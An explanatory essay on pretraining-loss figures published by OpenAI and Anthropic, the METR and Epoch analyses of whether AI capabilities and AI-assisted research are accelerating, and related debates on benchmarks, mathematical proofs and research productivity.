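Leading developers rarely publish their pretraining losses, so for years people argued about whether pretraining had plateaued without seeing the most relevant numbers. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed that developers agree not to train models past certain losses until they can monitor them better. Anthropic released its own curve twelve days later.

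### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures every model's loss on the same set of code, which comes from its own codebase and is kept out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so e^(−loss) is a typical probability. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a 37% chance, since e^(−0.99) is 0.37. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the rounded figures for the two oldest models, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the rest.

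| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki prefers to think of a base model as a compressor, because a program that predicts a file well can also store it in less space. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. A million tokens of code would take about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and about 137 kilobytes at Astra's.

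According to Cornelißen, he also connects a loss of 0.99 with the fluent conversation that made the first ChatGPT possible, and 0.91 with useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models. Large gains in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8. Soon after OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

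overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists two forecasts. A "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining itself could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and losses between about 0.68 and 0.70 should bring further transformative abilities. Pachocki does not know which abilities, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them yet.

All these abilities were matched to loss values in hindsight. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecast that doesn't specify the abilities is hard to get wrong. The models that solved the mathematical problems had also gone through RL training, so their low loss doesn't fully explain their success.

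### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

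The difference matters for Pachocki's second forecast. Starting from Astra's 0.761 in November 2026, OpenAI's released models would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range in spring 2027 at the faster rate, but not until 2029 or 2030 at the slower rate.

Cotra and colleagues left the unreleased model out of their fit. Including it would have made the recent fall look steeper, partly because of how OpenAI's chart dates models. The chart places released models at their release dates, often months after they finished pretraining, but places the unreleased model at its evaluation date.

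The flat stretch of the chart before 2026 and the steep one after it partly reflect which models OpenAI chose to sell. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss because it was larger, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, only matched it. So OpenAI could train a base model with a lower loss well before 2026, but it went back to releasing models with a higher loss, probably because large models cost more to run.

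### Delayed work arriving at once

The most mundane explanation comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. In gw's account, once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements together and then use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run of three to four months.

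gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The scaling law gives some support to gw. Under the law, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the same exponent, the yearly growth factor must be raised to the seventh power. A developer whose effective compute had been doubling each year would need 128-fold growth a year, or about 40-fold in the nine months from February to November. A developer whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need an absurd ten-million-fold growth a year.

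If the measurements are sound and the exponent is the same, OpenAI's released base models must have gained little effective compute before 2026, as gw describes. Tenfold growth per year for two years, released at once, would be a hundredfold increase, more than enough for the 40-fold jump in the first case. Alternatively, OpenAI may have found a method with a better exponent, which would be much more important and which the published losses don't rule out.

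The next year should help to show whether the faster progress of 2026 will last. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year. If 2026 was a year of catching up and progress returns to that average, OpenAI's best model should have a loss of about 0.69 in November 2027. If the 2026 rate continues, the loss should be about 0.58.

A third reading is that AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to such a burst, but in 2027 at the earliest (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). That suggests he doesn't regard the 2026 fall as that burst.

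### Whether the measurements mislead

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

The small sample is less of a problem here because all the models were tested on the same text. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy code, it is easy for all of them, so the differences between models mostly remain.

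Ord's objection to the choice of text is more serious. Developers have focused more on code when training recent models, so the models' loss on code could fall without the models getting better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models (8 billion to a trillion parameters) on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the main result.

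This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. None of the 19 models was on OpenAI's chart, and a company's own codebase is unusual text. If OpenAI's test set includes code that models wrote, newer models may predict it easily because it resembles earlier models' output.

Developers can also change the loss through choices that have little to do with ability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. Their extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss because it gives every Z a probability of zero. But a single change of method would normally shift the loss once, so it can't explain the whole decline in OpenAI's losses, from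 roughly 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.761 and then 0.732.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a more specific worry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can fit the same text into fewer tokens, and each token then contains more to predict. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and the supposedly flat stretch would contain an improvement of about 0.05.

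That switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall in 2026, but it could exaggerate the contrast with the earlier decline. With the 5% correction, the earlier decline would be nearer 0.037 a year, and the speed-up would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. Ivanov avoided the problem by converting losses to a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, and OpenAI could do the same.

### Anthropic's curve

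In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered Pachocki by reporting losses for models going back to Claude 1. The losses and dates below come from 机器之心.

| Models compared | Dates | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2023 – February 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 – April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
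| Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 | April – September 2026 | 0.250 to 0.243 | 0.017 |
| Unreleased internal models | August – November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

Only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's losses look far lower than OpenAI's, but the gap is not meaningful. Units alone can make a large difference. For example, if the average token of code is three and a half characters long, a loss of 0.76 per token equals 0.22 per character.

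Percentage changes are a rough way round the problem of units. Before 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year. For OpenAI, METR's slower line works out at between 2% and 3%. Since then both companies have reached about 20% a year, OpenAI on METR's faster line and Anthropic on its three internal models. (Percentages still depend on how predictable each company's test data are.)

Three internal models over three months are weak evidence for a trend. Anthropic's released models up to September do not show the sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in the company's 2026 curve. Much of the steepness comes from mixing released models with internal ones, which are plotted as soon as Anthropic has them rather than at release. Anthropic had an internal model at 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2 at 0.237. Some of the apparent slowness also comes from which models Anthropic released,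 since Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2.

Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's explanation well, since a company that had fallen behind on pretraining would have more to catch up on. Anthropic's curve also makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is a quirk of OpenAI's codebase, because Anthropic uses different data.

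### More compute or better methods

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. Some of these were the most capable models available when they were released. xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, says algorithmic progress has been so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its abilities than its training compute.

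That is good evidence that methods matter a lot, but it doesn't show that compute didn't increase. If an earlier Claude model took 10^25 operations, a later one could have used nearly ten times as much and stayed below the limit. Kaplan also says that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A company can use more and more compute to discover methods that reduce the compute needed for the final training run. Anyone who looked only at that run would then conclude that progress now takes almost no additional compute.

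### Models with the same loss and different abilities

A base model's loss cannot reflect anything the model learns after pretraining. Kaplan's best examples are OpenAI's own models. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported in 机器之心 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
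| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all having a loss of 0.279 but scoring 130, 133 and 140.

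Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. The test measures how well a model predicts the next token of existing code, so a model that needs a page of reasoning to find a bug has no chance to write it.

Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and the finished model's release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' models would give the same result.

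The opposite puzzle appears in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but METR found no matching break in capability indexes, including its own. A possible explanation, from a METR note of 5 December described by Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and OpenAI's models have relied on this and on low loss to different degrees over time. For example, an index could rise 14 points in each of two years, with 12 points from better use of tokens and 2 from lower loss in the first year, then 4 and 10 in the second. The index would show no break even though the contribution from loss had grown fivefold.

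The note is a research update that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and its argument depends on two large changes cancelling out. The cancellation would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved people and chips from RL to pretraining. 机器之心 provides some evidence for the idea, reporting that OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. If METR is right, tests that forbid written reasoning should show a break in early 2026 even though the general indexes do not.

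### Whether pretraining had plateaued

The claim that pretraining had plateaued became popular in November 2024, when Sutskever made it and the press reported that OpenAI's Orion model, later released as GPT-4.5, was disappointing. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the press was right that the improvement was smaller.

Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a drop of 0.034 takes only about twice the effective compute. Gwern suggested at the time that the disappointing models might have had ten times GPT-4's compute, which should have lowered the loss to about 0.81. On those numbers, the improvement fell well short of the scaling law's prediction. But if GPT-4.5 used the newer tokenizer and the 5% correction applies, the improvement is equivalent to about six times the effective compute, and most of the shortfall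 disappears. OpenAI could largely settle whether there was a shortfall by publishing a corrected loss and the model's training compute.

Pretraining did not hit a ceiling in 2024. The loss fell by another 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and Astra, about as much as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. Raschka, who maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was merely boring, feels vindicated and expects further gains from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

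Sceptics can still make a weaker claim, that lower loss no longer improves capabilities much. The capability indexes show no break, which gives this claim some support. The mathematical results are evidence against it, although RL may have contributed a good deal to them.

### Falling loss and returns to compute

Loss can fall quickly over time even if returns are diminishing steeply, as long as effective compute grows fast enough. The chart plots loss only against dates, so measuring returns would also require knowing what OpenAI put in.

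Interpreting the losses also requires knowing the irreducible loss, or floor, which Pachocki lists among the things nobody knows. The floor of 1.87 found for web text can't be used here, because OpenAI's models already have a far lower loss on code. The table shows what the same losses would imply under different floors, using the exponent of 0.155 from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute from GPT-4 to Astra | Further growth needed to get from 0.732 to 0.68 | Share of the reducible loss this removes |
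|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 1.6 times | 7% |
| 0.40 | 9 times | 3 times | 16% |
| 0.60 | 70 times | 25 times | 39% |
| 0.65 | 240 times | 660 times | 63% |

All four floors fit the two losses. If the floor is at zero, OpenAI can reach 0.68 with a modest improvement. If it is at 0.65, the same step takes more effective compute than going from GPT-4 to Astra did, and little improvement remains after it. Pachocki points out that near the floor, small improvements in loss would correspond to large leaps. In the last row, a model would have to learn nearly two-thirds of the predictable patterns in the code that the previous model had missed.

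The exponent may also be wrong for OpenAI's code, since it comes from different models and text. OpenAI could estimate the exponent and the floor by training models of different sizes with a single method and plotting their losses against compute. It would then have to check the result on the next large model, since a curve that fits the small models can still give the wrong floor.

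## Whether measured capabilities are slowing or speeding up

A base model's loss doesn't reflect anything the model learns after pretraining, so finding out whether AI is improving faster requires testing finished models. Most of the debate relies on two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, and both began rising faster in 2024. Improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again in late 2025. Researchers disagree about the cause, and therefore about what will happen next.

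### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 37 according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The method gives each model an ability and each question or test a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built in the same way, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

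P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time, and one three units better succeeds 95%.

An explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says the index can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. As models approach the maximum score on easy benchmarks, harder ones replace them, so the index has no maximum. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index's units to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistician's assumptions, so ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points near the bottom.

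METR's time horizon has more natural units. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR builds it. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each AI model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

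Here p is the chance of success, and t is the time the task takes people. For each model, α reflects its ability and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side of the equation is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). GPT-4's is about 4 minutes.

A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours tends to complete some four-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Under METR's formula, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if every run were independent. The actual figure was 83%.

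### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI publishes the index scores of individual models. The table follows some of the leading ones.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 12 |
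| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 14 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The latter would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The 90% figure depends heavily on where the earlier trend begins. Scores rose about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, and about 17 a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, roughly four times as fast. But if the earlier trend starts with InstructGPT, which OpenAI released only two months before GPT-3.5 and which scored 104.6, the earlier pace was about 10 points a year and the later pace was only 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's intervals for the older models are also wide (GPT-4's runs from about 115 to 133), so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size.

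A speed-up could be a single change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which was more likely by fitting eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. This is a better comparison than measuring how closely each curve fits all the data, since a flexible curve can match the past and still forecast badly.

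Three of the measures had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and the mathematics index. The best forecasts of these came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the result only weakly favours a single change of pace. The data also end too early to test whether AI-assisted research sped up progress during 2026.

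The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them much for such conditions. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which also makes a change hard to detect. The exception is still useful because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

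The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may have sped up together because of a shared flaw in how people measure AI, since benchmarks and models shape each other. If developers trained models more heavily on the kind of task that both measures contain, the agreement between the measures would be weaker evidence than it seems that capabilities are speeding up.

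### Measuring models that can do a week's work

Time horizons have kept growing quickly, but the estimates have become much less precise. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model's horizon might have been about the same as Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long.

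Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Todd had used Anthropic's internal capability index to predict about 40 hours, but METR could not test that directly because the longest task in its suite took people 30 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the times humans need for the added tasks are estimates, and errors in them directly affect the time horizons calculated from them.

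*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter. METR's average leaves out failed attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individual engineers differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

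An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend up or down, but only an error that grows with task length would change its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian worry about the tasks used to measure time horizons. Nobody knows whether a task that takes people 200 hours is much harder for AI than one that takes 100. If it isn't, time horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If longer projects require some skill that short ones don't, time horizons could stall while models continued to improve at everything else.

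### The dispute over Anthropic's trend

Evidence that progress sped up again comes mainly from one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies, for its public evidence, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

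Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

According to Globaia, METR interprets the lower figure, 1.4, in two ways. If Anthropic trailed the leaders in 2025, some of its later gains came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, the old scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low.

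METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the feedback from AI assistance compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed after it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, and it pulled ahead until its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up like this in 2024. It doubled in speed in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later. If the industry's speed had doubled both times, it would now be moving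 four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

Epoch AI's scores fit much of this account. OpenAI gained only 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, then 23 points in the 16 months to GPT-5.2. Anthropic gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. The 1.4 figure also fits, because including companies that had already sped up makes the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller.

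Anthropic's scores are one difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could reason at length before answering, and it scored 7.5 points above its predecessor from four months earlier. But Anthropic's best score then rose less than 5 points in the next seven months. If nostalgebraist is right, the late-2025 break must have come from using RL on a much larger scale rather than from adopting RL.

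METR had access to Anthropic's data on RL and training compute, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That finding doesn't rule out a shift of compute from pretraining to RL, or better RL methods. METR may have good reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders cannot check them.

It is also disputed whether the data show a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace. His main objection to that reading, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, which raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

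dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Much of the apparent change of pace would then be a one-off gain. dprkay also raises a problem of timing, because a new model needs months to affect the models that come after it. A speed-up that began in October 2025 would have to come from AI help that researchers already had by then, when models were much weaker. This supports METR's view that other causes mattered at the start. dprkay nonetheless suspects that progress is now about twice as fast as before, and that for much of 2026 it was nearer 1.5 times.

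The explanations lead to different forecasts. The recent trend in dprkay's charts is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. The table shows how many points Anthropic would gain from now on in three cases. In the third case, the pace doubles over a year.

| What happens to the pace | Gain in 6 months | Gain in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 15 points a year | 7.5 | 15 |
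| Stays at 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 |
| Starts at 29 and keeps accelerating | 17 | 42 |

If AI assistance compounds, scores should follow something like the last row. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic should stay near the middle row, as OpenAI did after its own speed-up. If RL has only caught up with pretraining in scale, a one-off effect suggested by a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, scores should follow the top row. After six months the last two rows differ by less than 3 points, too little to distinguish with such noisy scores, but the gap should be large enough to see by late 2027.

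Looking at other companies is a quicker test. Models also write much of the code at OpenAI and Google, so if AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, those companies should show a second break too. The evidence so far gives nostalgebraist some support, because the capability indexes had no break in 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

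On many tests, models have little left to gain. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, each based on one that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%.

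A single-try score doesn't distinguish questions a model always fails from questions it usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong. Suppose a model scores 97%. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, its consistent score is also 97%. If it instead has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, it gets a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97^5). The drop in the real scores means that many of the failures are on questions the models can usually answer.

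The consistent score therefore leaves 14 points of room to measure progress, instead of about 3. It also matters more to a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so using more computation per answer will probably not remove most of these errors.

Scores can also flatten well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a ceiling that no model can pass because the prompt leaves out information that the answer depends on:

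R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose someone asks for a wedding speech, and there are 10 bits of uncertainty about what would please the couple. If the request removes 7 bits, the ceiling is 0.7 for a model of any size. Telling the model about the couple might remove another 2 bits and raise the ceiling to 0.9. The last bit may depend on tastes that nobody can specify.

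Majumdar looked for such ceilings in benchmarks on which the five best models had nearly the same score. The top scores on these benchmarks were nearly perfect in mathematics, but most were well below the maximum in writing. The theory predicts this pattern, but similar scores at one moment can also mean that the leading companies are stuck on the same problem. A writing score may also stay low because the graders disagree, in which case better writing would hardly raise it.

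### What the mathematical proofs add

Famous open problems avoid the cap, since there is always a harder one to try. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Computers calculate determinants quickly even for large tables, but the proofs establish that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

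A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month. The conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it.

These results are strong evidence against a ceiling at or below the level of the best human mathematicians, but poor evidence about the rate of improvement. A problem is either solved or not, and companies rarely say how many problems their models attempted. Going from three proofs in 200 attempts one year to twelve in 200 the next would be a fourfold improvement. Twelve in 800 would cost more but leave the success rate unchanged.

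Sceptics object that mathematics is unusually easy to check, which helps both in RL training and when people use a model. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and the proof checker Lean can identify the correct proof. Proofs therefore measure a model's best attempt. Most jobs depend on its typical attempt, because there is usually no program that can pick out the best one. A manager who received 300 business plans, three of them good, would have to find those three without one.

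The objection limits how far the results generalise, but they are still impressive, because human mathematicians could also check their proofs and had not solved these problems. Much programming work can also be checked, and programming is an enormous industry, so rapid progress confined to checkable work could still change a good deal of the economy.

METR's November update included tasks whose results are harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

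Such results show that judgement lags behind programming, but they are weak evidence about whether judgement is improving more slowly. If the designs went from hopeless to nearly useful in a year, the number of useful ones would have stayed at zero. To measure the trend, METR would need to repeat the exercise with older and newer models and grade how good their designs are.

### Why many users notice little change

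On many everyday tasks, people notice little improvement in newer models. A model that already writes clear emails or converts recipes correctly has almost no room to improve at these tasks, so Fogelson and colleagues expect small models to catch up on them.

Someone who asks a chatbot ten simple questions a day will get a wrong answer about every three days if the model is right 97% of the time, and about once a week if it is right 98.5% of the time. Halving the error rate is a considerable technical achievement, but the user may not notice it for a month. A company that chains 100 such steps together without checking them would notice at once, because its chance of finishing without an error would rise from about 5% to 22%.

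## Whether better training methods are getting harder to find

Models have improved partly because researchers found better ways to train them, and developers will depend on such methods even more if compute growth slows. These methods are getting harder to find if research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, is falling.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known measurements come from outside AI. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this equation:

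growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The economists' clearest case is Moore's law. Chipmakers kept doubling transistor density about every two years, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the economists estimated this from the research spending of dozens of semiconductor companies between 1971 and 2014, and the increase means that research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major American crops grew a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

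Chip density doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. (In the earlier flywheel example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took 30% more.) Some of the extra research may be wasted, since researchers in a crowded field duplicate some of each other's work.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. In absolute terms, each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971. Percentages are still the better measure of whether exponential growth can last, and by that measure Moore's law lasted because the industry kept adding researchers.

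Asterisk's essay argues that Bloom and colleagues are wrong to infer the supply of ideas from growth in output, because an invention raises output only if somebody uses it. If plant breeders develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

The essay draws on a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and others, who counted patents instead. The average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977. That rise is too uncertain to rely on, but the ratio has clearly not collapsed. Firms also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, which are patents whose text differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones. The stock market value of the average patent, however, has fallen. The essay concludes that firms invent as well as ever, but that markets have become worse at rewarding the most productive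 ones.

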